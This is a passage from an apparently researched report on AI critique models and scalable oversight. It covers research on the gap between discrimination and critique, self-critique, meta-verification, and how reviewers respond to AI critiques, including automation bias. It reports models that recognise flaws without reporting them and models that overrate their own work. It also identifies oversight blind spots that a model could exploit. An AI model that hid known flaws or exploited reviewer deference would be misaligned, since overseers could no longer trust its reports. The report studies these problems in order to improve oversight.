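The most interesting gap is between the win rates for discrimination and critique. If discrimination reaches 62% and critique only 57%, the model has some information about the quality of its answers that its critiques did not convey to the person judging those answers. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap on summaries and on four artificial tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques.

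| Task | What a critique has to state | Which selected better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | A flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer violates | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | The wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Critique |
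| Answering questions about a passage | Which question has a wrong answer, and the right answer | Critique |

Critique can do better than discrimination because a person or program checks each critique, so the model can offer a guess and have it rejected if it is wrong. The discriminator gets no such check. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critique would lose its lead if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this on the artificial tasks. The advantage is still real in practice, because a reviewer would normally check the critiques.

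On summaries, the most realistic task, larger models were better at both discrimination and critique, but discrimination stayed ahead by about the same amount. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the selection of answers, though it still appeared to fall short of selection by discrimination. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shifted in critique's favour as models grew, but on questions about a passage it shifted in discrimination's favour.

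The gap on summaries may have causes other than the model detecting flaws and not reporting them. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a reviewer's writing style and learn that this person's summaries tend to be poor, which would help it predict which summaries have flaws without identifying any. The ground truth also came from people, who often missed flaws.

McAleese and colleagues later found a problem with using a discriminator to measure what a model can recognise. They trained discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest one was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in those cases. If the discriminator had captured everything the model could recognise, the critics should have found very few of them.

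A model can therefore be better at critiquing than a trained classifier reveals, even though the comparison was designed to find the opposite. Closing the gap would show only that critiques convey as much as the classifier detects, and both could still miss something the model can recognise. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to draw out a model's knowledge, and they left measuring the gap to later work.

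Saunders and colleagues had suggested two reasons why critics might do better. Writing out an objection could help a model reason, whereas their discriminator had to answer immediately. Critics might also point out flaws that people do not yet know about. If programmers all overlook a common security hole, they will label the affected code as secure, and a classifier will learn the same mistake. A critic could still describe the hole, and a programmer might recognise the problem once it was explained.

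### Whether self-critique keeps up with better answers

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are harder to find, so its ability to criticise itself has to improve just to stay equally useful. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested this by having five models of different strengths critique their own summaries. The share of summaries in which reviewers found nothing to criticise was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest.

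Stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a reviewer had found a flaw. Their mistakes became harder to find, but their ability to critique them improved faster. The larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained almost nothing from trying. The pattern was similar but less consistent on the artificial tasks.

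Saunders and colleagues did not claim that the trend holds generally. Their training data contained more critiques of answers from strong models than from weak ones, though they thought this mattered little. They had also trained the models only by imitation, and did not know whether the trend would hold if both answers and critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. A more basic problem is that reviewers decided which critiques were helpful, so an error that neither the model nor the reviewer could see would not have appeared in the results.

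More recent tests of untrained self-critique are less encouraging. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered a question twice, then read both answers and gave a new answer with its reasons. They call this final response a critique, although it is not a list of flaws. In most cases, the critiques were no more accurate than the first answers.

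Two fairly small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, were tested more closely on critiquing pairs of their own earlier answers. When one answer was right and the other wrong, Gemma's critique gave the right answer 42.3% of the time and Qwen's 55.5%. When both were right, Qwen kept the correct answer in 98.4% of cases. When both were wrong, it found the correct answer in only 1.1%. Qwen seems to have accepted almost anything on which its two attempts agreed. The case where both were wrong is a harsh test of criticism, though, because the model had to solve the problem and not just notice that something was wrong.

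DeepSeekMath-V2, a much stronger model for mathematical proofs, had a similar weakness at first. When Shao and colleagues prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separately trained critic easily found flaws. It could repair a proof using the critic's feedback, so the weakness was in judging its own work.

Shao and colleagues corrected this by basing 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the quality of the model's self-assessment. The self-assessment earned credit for scoring the proof accurately and for reporting real problems. The full reward of 1 required both a correct proof and an accurate assessment. A model that wrote a fatally flawed proof received nothing if it called the proof perfect, but could still receive 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately.

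The researchers then had the trained model make 32 attempts at each of a set of problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs it rated highest scored considerably higher than its average proof, but DeepSeek's own critic did the scoring, so this is more evidence that two closely related models agree than that the proofs are correct. Shao and colleagues report that on contest problems the model failed to solve completely even after a much longer search, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Human experts had assessed the best proofs from that search.

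Saunders and colleagues' results suggested that self-critique improves with model size. DeepSeek's experience suggests that it also depends on what the model is rewarded for. DeepSeek's model could repair its proofs, but it still overrated them until training penalised it for overrating.

### Critiques of critiques

A second critic could check the first for mistakes, as the meta-verifier does in DeepSeekMath-V2. To label new proofs, the system critiques each proof several times, which makes it more likely that at least one critique finds a subtle flaw. It counts a reported problem only if most of several meta-verifier assessments confirm it, which limits false alarms.

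Shao and colleagues say that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, for both people and models. But the meta-verifier can check only what the critic reports. If every attempt by the critic misses the same flaw, the proof gets full marks.

Wen and colleagues tested whether critiques of critiques are easier for people to get right. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom worked full-time in data annotation, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two of these answers and critiqued them, giving their own verdict. A third group read the same two answers and two critiques of them before giving a verdict. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

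Accuracy rose at every stage, but later participants could also draw on more people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared a single critique of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques, with roughly the same total effort on each side. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | One answer | One critique | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
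| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 percentage points. The critique of critiques beat the vote by more than one question only in mathematics and figure reasoning, and the two tied in Chinese reading. Most of the improvement over a single answer apparently came from having more people consider each question, and the extra level of critique added little.

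A third level, tested on two subjects, did somewhat better. It reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes of similar effort. Participants did not generally need more time at the higher levels. In English reading, the average fell from 18.4 minutes for a direct answer to 14.2 for a third-level critique. These times cover only the last person's work and exclude the time spent writing the earlier answers and critiques.

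When AI supplies the earlier stages, this labour costs much less. Wen and colleagues had two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, write answers and critiques for harder mathematics and English questions. Both versions were more accurate than the participants working alone. The researchers excluded questions that a model always or never answered correctly. The participants then gave their own answers after reading varying amounts of the model's work, with these percentages correct:

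| Questions and model | No AI help | AI answers | AI answers and critiques | Also AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Reading the model's answers improved people's accuracy by far the most. Adding its critiques helped in three of the four cases, but by a clear margin in only one. Adding critiques of those critiques then made people less accurate in three of the four.

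Wen and colleagues emphasise that people did better than the AI had done at the previous stage. This was true in ten of twelve comparisons, which is hopeful for oversight because the participants were improving on a model that was better at the questions than they were. But both exceptions came when people were reading AI critiques, and scores at neighbouring stages often differ by only one or two questions. The experiment gives reasonable support for one layer of AI critique but little for adding more.

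### Judging work that has no answer key

All these tests had correct answers, planted bugs or at least a source text to check against, but research proposals have none of these. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model reads two proposals and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

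Even the researchers found it hard to agree. Ten of them, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about.

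To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores from a confident researcher differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that, on the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Almost all the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%.

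With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test is little help in ranking the models. It does show that progress on other tasks has not reliably carried over to this one. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but it did not consistently help the other models tested at different effort settings.

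Some of the models' mistakes came from factors unrelated to the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. A critique model with the same bias might criticize a proposal for straying from its question and miss a fatal weakness in its method.

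A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. The criticism is fair if the result is meant to show the best that either could do, but it matters less for judging how models would perform as quick first readers, because they would have similarly little time in that job.

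TASTE tests whether models can predict which proposal researchers will prefer, and does not ask them to write critiques. A model that does badly at this might still point out a missing control experiment, which a researcher could then confirm, much as CriticGPT found bugs in code that a classifier had passed with high confidence. But the low scores are a reason not to let a model decide which of its objections matter most, since that requires the kind of judgement TASTE measures.

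## What reviewers gain from critiques

A reviewer who reads a critique might notice more flaws, judge more accurately whether an answer is right, or finish sooner. Researchers have tested all three with people, but in most experiments they counted the flaws reviewers noticed. Flaws are easier to study than accuracy because people can list them for any answer, whereas scoring accuracy requires knowing which answers are correct.

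### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues gave reviewers topic-based summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. They chose passages longer than any in the critic's training data because they expected help to matter more when there was more to read.

For each question, the model that served as the critic wrote one summary and a person wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six reviewers worked on each question, two per summary, one with critiques and one without. None had seen the passage before, and they had no time limit. Their task was to write as many different critiques as they could think of.

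Assisted reviewers saw up to eight model-written critiques, each with its helpfulness score. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own review and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. They reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted reviewers.

Assisted reviewers took most of their critiques from the model. They adopted about as many as unassisted reviewers wrote, so they must have written only about half that number themselves. Some of the adopted critiques probably described flaws the reviewers would have found anyway. The increase was largest for minor flaws and omissions from the summary, but assisted reviewers also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies.

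The critiques also lowered reviewers' opinions of the summaries. Without critiques, reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a convincing but mistaken critique would also lower a rating.

The misleading summaries are a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer described the planted flaw, checked whether the reviewers had found it, and judged whether the reviewers' other critiques were valid.

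| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques that made a new point | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. More than half the assisted reviewers still missed the planted flaw. The share of valid critiques barely changed, which suggests that reviewers did not improve by accepting everything they saw. But assisted reviewers wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary.

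The critic learned from critiques written by people in the same pool as these reviewers. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as using the model to make their reviewers more careful. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can help people find flaws they could have found themselves, which is less than scalable oversight ultimately requires.

Reviewers who were given critiques spent only slightly longer on each summary than those who weren't. The extra time came from writing more, with each additional critique adding about a minute. Highlighting the quotations that supported each critique saved just under a minute but did not help reviewers find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretch of text that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

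### Starting from the critic's draft

The reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' experiment were experienced Python programmers who typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English. In the assisted condition, their critique form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, delete or edit these comments and add their own.

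Reviewers often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. When given a draft, they mostly selected from the critic's findings instead of writing a separate review.

Other people from the same pool then compared the critiques, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written each one. They had a description of the known bug, and nobody rated their own work. For bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, these were the results:

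| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT against an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so it is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. Both intervals would still lie above 50% if they were twice as wide. But the two results are too close to show whether raters preferred the critic's work with or without a person's changes. For planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

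In the separate ratings, assisted reviewers wrote much more comprehensive critiques than unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers helped by deleting comments, which removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT's, though still more than the critiques people wrote alone.

At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams also made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did alone at any of its length settings. This is good evidence for keeping a person involved. But reviewers seldom added comments, so the teams relied heavily on the critic to find the bug.

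CriticGPT also caught far more planted bugs than unassisted people did. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why. They thought people missed more bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some of the bugs were difficult. They also said some people could surely outperform the models, but the reviewers in the study were representative of those who worked on ChatGPT.

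The paper reports only one reviewing time, the fifty-minute median. It gives no separate figure for reviewers who started with a draft, so readers cannot tell from the experiment whether the draft saved time.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues used their critic to check training data that had been rated "flawless". Reviewers downgraded 24% of the answers the critic had flagged, compared with 6% on a second rating without critiques. Most of these answers contained no code, which also suggests that the critic's skill carries over to tasks other than coding.

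The critic's choice of answers could account for some or all of this difference. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second reviewer would downgrade 60 of them without help. If the critic flags 250 answers and these include all 60, an unassisted reviewer would downgrade 24% of the flagged answers:

60 / 250 = 0.24

In this invented case, reading the critiques adds nothing. If the critic flags 500 answers instead, selection can account for at most 12%, and the critiques must have influenced the rest. The comparison therefore depends on how many answers the critic flagged. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of reading the critiques, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flagged answers and show the critiques to only one group.

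Picking the right answers to reread would still be useful, since people could skip the other 750. But neither percentage comes from answers whose errors were independently known, so some of the downgrades may have been mistakes, particularly those by reviewers who had just read a critique.

### Choosing the correct program

In most of their experiments, McAleese and colleagues assumed that a reviewer who catches more flaws will also give better ratings for training. They tested part of this assumption with difficult competition problems, for which a set of tests shows whether a program works. Reviewers saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the working program and could not run any code.

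People did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers describe the results as broadly negative. People did need help, because their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder.

This result matters as much as the encouraging ones, because reviewers in RLHF often have to choose the better of two answers. The task also reveals a weakness that counting flaws can hide. A critic may make several valid points about both programs but miss the bug that makes one of them fail, which leaves the reviewer unsure which to choose.

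The researchers blame a mismatch in computation, because ChatGPT made many attempts at each problem while the early critic wrote only one critique of each program. Reviewers also had no obvious way to check a critique, since they could not run the programs. The experiment shows that this particular kind of help was inadequate, but a better critic might succeed. The researchers thought the task would be useful for testing stronger critics.

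Saunders and colleagues had a similar experience two years earlier. They first asked people to compare answers, and only later to list flaws instead. For the comparisons, they treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct verdict. Assistance made the comparisons faster. Critiques written by people also made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers abandoned the design because detecting an effect required much more work and labelling.

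The success of the human-written critiques shows that a good enough critique can improve a person's verdict, but the models' critiques apparently weren't good enough. The more recent experiment by Wen and colleagues also gives only limited support for a gain in accuracy, since people who had already read an AI's answers usually improved little when they also read its critiques.

### Reviews with a perfect critic

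*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers would save time if the critic found everything, by giving some developers a review that listed every planted issue. The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience and completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

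For a third of the reviews, participants started without an existing review. For another third, they started with a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4. For the final third, they started with a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written and ChatGPT had rephrased. Participants believed this review was also AI-generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
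|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually all |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led human reviewers to report more issues, but not more of the planted ones. The reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the human reviewers found few of those that ChatGPT had missed. For example, ChatGPT missed a serious bug in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal but used base 8 instead of base 16.

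To find out whether the other issues mattered, two developers rated their severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues people found by themselves averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. The developers' ratings agreed only loosely, but they support Tufano and colleagues' conclusion that the AI review mainly helped people report low-severity problems.

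The complete review led people to report the planted issues, since they only had to leave the comments in place. But they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for people who wrote their reviews from scratch. The researchers attribute the extra time to understanding each comment and checking it against the code.

None of the differences in time or confidence was statistically significant. Each condition had only 24 reviews, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect real differences. It found no sign of the large time saving one might expect from a perfect critic, though it doesn't establish that AI reviews slow people down.

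### Review time at work

Field studies disagree about how critiques affect review time, partly because they measure different things. A pull request may stay open for hours while nobody is looking at it, so the time until it closes doesn't measure the reviewer's effort.

Meta measured both in a randomised trial in late 2024, which Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. In the system tested, a person comments on a code change and a model proposes a fix. The trial concerned AI-written fixes rather than critiques, but it shows what happens when reviewers receive additional AI output.

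When reviewers could see the fixes, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent over 5% more time looking at them. The fixes were meant for the code's author, but reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. Meta then ran a second trial in which reviewers saw the fixes only if they expanded them. Review time no longer differed significantly from that of the group without AI, and authors accepted about as many fixes as before.

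*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a larger increase in the time to close pull requests after a company introduced a review bot. Developers accepted 73.8% of the bot's comments, but the average time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes in one project, but fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes in another.

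The study compared the periods before and after the bot arrived, so other changes in the work may have affected the figures. A longer closing time could also be worthwhile if developers used it to fix real bugs.

In contrast, *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a study of AI and developers' productivity, cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened the average review by 23% and cut the time per line of code by 40%. A controlled experiment of this size is stronger evidence about time than a before-and-after comparison, but a shorter review is an improvement only if engineers still catch the defects that matter.

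The largest saving came in a narrower task, checking warnings from static analysers, which are programs that look for bugs without running the code. They often produce false alarms that somebody has to investigate. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations from a language model cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three.

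The results may differ from those of Tufano and colleagues' experiment because the reviewers would have done different work without help. Someone checking a warning has to investigate whether a particular claim is true, and an explanation can replace much of that work. Someone reviewing a whole program has to read the code anyway, so each AI comment is another claim to check.

### Comments acted on and bugs missed

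OpenAI's deployed critic provides evidence on a much larger scale. About half of its comments lead to a code change. Trębacz and colleagues report a rate of 53% for comments on changes written by people and 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The critic commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex.

More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. The team noticed that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later, but it gave no figures and had no comparison group. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

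A programmer's response to a comment on their code doesn't always show whether the comment is correct. In a talk about her work with colleagues, Maja Trębacz described dismissing comments on her own old code, then finding after an hour's investigation that the critic was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

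AI code reviews can raise meaningful issues that human reviewers do not mention. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 human comments on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in only 10% of cases. It also raised many additional issues, of which about 40% were meaningful. A reviewer could benefit from these, but would have to sort through a larger number of unhelpful ones.

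The best recent evidence on missed bugs comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 1,000 bugs from the histories of open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the code, and people had found the other half later. The researchers gave each original code change to AI critics without telling them it contained a bug.

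The best critic, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. The second figure is especially encouraging because human reviewers could have used help with those bugs.

The critics' performance was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 bugs from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so finding them more often required knowledge of the rest of the code. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't measure how much of a reviewer's time the critics would waste.

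Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best critic together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs, while people alone catch 50%. But the 50% is simply the proportion of bugs in the benchmark that human reviewers had caught. The combined figure adds the critic's share of the remaining half:

50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

This assumes that reviewers would still catch everything they caught before and would accept every correct comment from the critic. Nobody reviewed the code with the critic's help. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, a similar calculation would have been too optimistic. People found about 50% of the planted issues alone and ChatGPT found about 42%, so together they should have found about 71% if their findings were independent. Reviewers assisted by ChatGPT found only 50%. ChatGPT may have found mostly the same issues that people would have found without it,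 or people may have searched less once they had its review.

In these experiments, model-written critiques most clearly helped reviewers report more real flaws, although many of the extra flaws were minor. There is much weaker evidence that critiques lead to more correct verdicts, and the two direct tests at OpenAI found no significant improvement. Critiques saved time when people compared answers or checked individual warnings, but the controlled experiments in which people wrote full reviews of summaries and code found no reliable time savings.

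## When reviewers trust the helper too much

A critic's comment can save a reviewer effort by showing them where to look, or by giving them a verdict to copy without checking the answer. Reviews get faster in both cases, so we can't tell from review time alone whether reviewers are still checking.

Copying can be hard to beat. Suppose a helper's verdicts are right 75% of the time. A reviewer who always agrees is also right 75% of the time. A reviewer who sometimes overrules the helper changes that figure by:

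wrong verdicts overruled − right verdicts overruled

If a helper is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who overrules 40% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones corrects 10% of all cases and introduces errors in 7.5%, so their accuracy is 77.5%. If the helper improves to 95% and the reviewer behaves the same way, they correct 2% of cases and introduce errors in 9.5%. Their accuracy is then 87.5%, which is lower than if they had agreed with every verdict. As helpers improve, people therefore have to get much better at picking out the wrong verdicts for their review to improve accuracy.

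### Automation bias and confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tendencies that make this harder. Automation bias is assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias might approve the file-access function because the critic did not object to its path test. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. It might lead a reviewer to notice everything in the code that looks right and give little thought to the one line that looks wrong.

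Automation bias can lead people to miss problems that software doesn't flag (errors of omission) or act on its incorrect warnings (errors of commission). In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made both kinds of error when using software that warns of prescribing errors. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a flaw that a critique model hallucinated makes an error of commission. The software still helped, since participants made far fewer prescribing errors when it warned them correctly.

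A heavy workload probably makes automation bias worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that reached this conclusion, and *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* attributes the effect to people's limited working memory, with a heavy mental load leaving them less certain of their own decisions and more likely to rely on the machine.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* measured the effect of workload on people supervising an automated system. For each unit their workload rose above their own usual level, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the system had missed. However, people whose workload was generally high did no worse than others. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias, though the researchers had expected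 them to. If workload does matter, a critic that adds a page of comments could encourage the reviewer to trust it just by giving them more to read.

### Answering what they knew and deferring otherwise

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model or people working alone, an encouraging result for human oversight. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, so they seemed to get reliable answers from an unreliable source by questioning it well.

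Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and a replication with a stronger model found the same pattern.

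Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.7) = 79%

The person and model together do better than the model alone, even though the person never judges whether any of the model's answers are sound. This advantage disappears once the model has all the knowledge the person has.

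The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They probably asked more about questions they found hard, which would also explain why longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. The strategy also can't explain the improvement on Bowman and colleagues' other test, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On that test, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people and the model may have contributed different skills to that task.

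### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from what they already knew. The topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about them, and then gave final answers. Half also read arguments the model wrote for both possible answers. People's first guesses were right 55% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. After the chat, people who didn't see the arguments scored 69%, significantly less than they would have scored by copying the model. Those who saw the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

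The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but they produced no significant improvement overall. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model got the question wrong when asked directly. In 40 of these, they noticed contradictions between the model's replies or worked out the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the chat. Looking for contradictions is a sensible test, but it won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

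The main study gave people more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to guide them. When the task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the guidance suggested looking up "klaku" and "krixa", the words that differed between the two translations.

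GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. People with the guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group was more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, even though the participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and was not part of the random assignment, but the contrast suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers brought both good and bad researchers closer to its own level of accuracy.

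Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, but it persisted in a second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

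Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and d is the chance that the research would expose it if it were wrong. If the research finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

After finding no error, a specialist who would expose 80% of wrong answers can be 94% confident in the answer, while a novice who would expose only 10% should be just 77% confident, hardly more than before the search. Some increase in confidence is therefore reasonable even when the answer is wrong, and does not by itself prove confirmation bias. The participants' explanations are better evidence, since they suggest that people took an unsuccessful search as support for the AI without considering how likely the search was to succeed. Experts who examined the guidance for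 the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a novice towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues say their results are weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They tested simple methods, not longer debates or trained critics, on questions with two possible answers, and their participants were not experts in the subjects. GPT-4 suggested what people should investigate, whereas a trained critic would have claimed that a particular step was wrong. The researchers expect the bias may be weaker with better methods or with reviewers who find the answers easier to assess.

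### Critiques as claims to check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a specific objection helps a judge weaker than the model under review. The judges were language models, so the study does not show how people would respond.

In each test, a model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of that model, agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also assesses solutions after reading only the solver's defence of its own work. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

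Elasky and colleagues also examined the judges' explanations for their correct verdicts, to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with critic | Own checking, without critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
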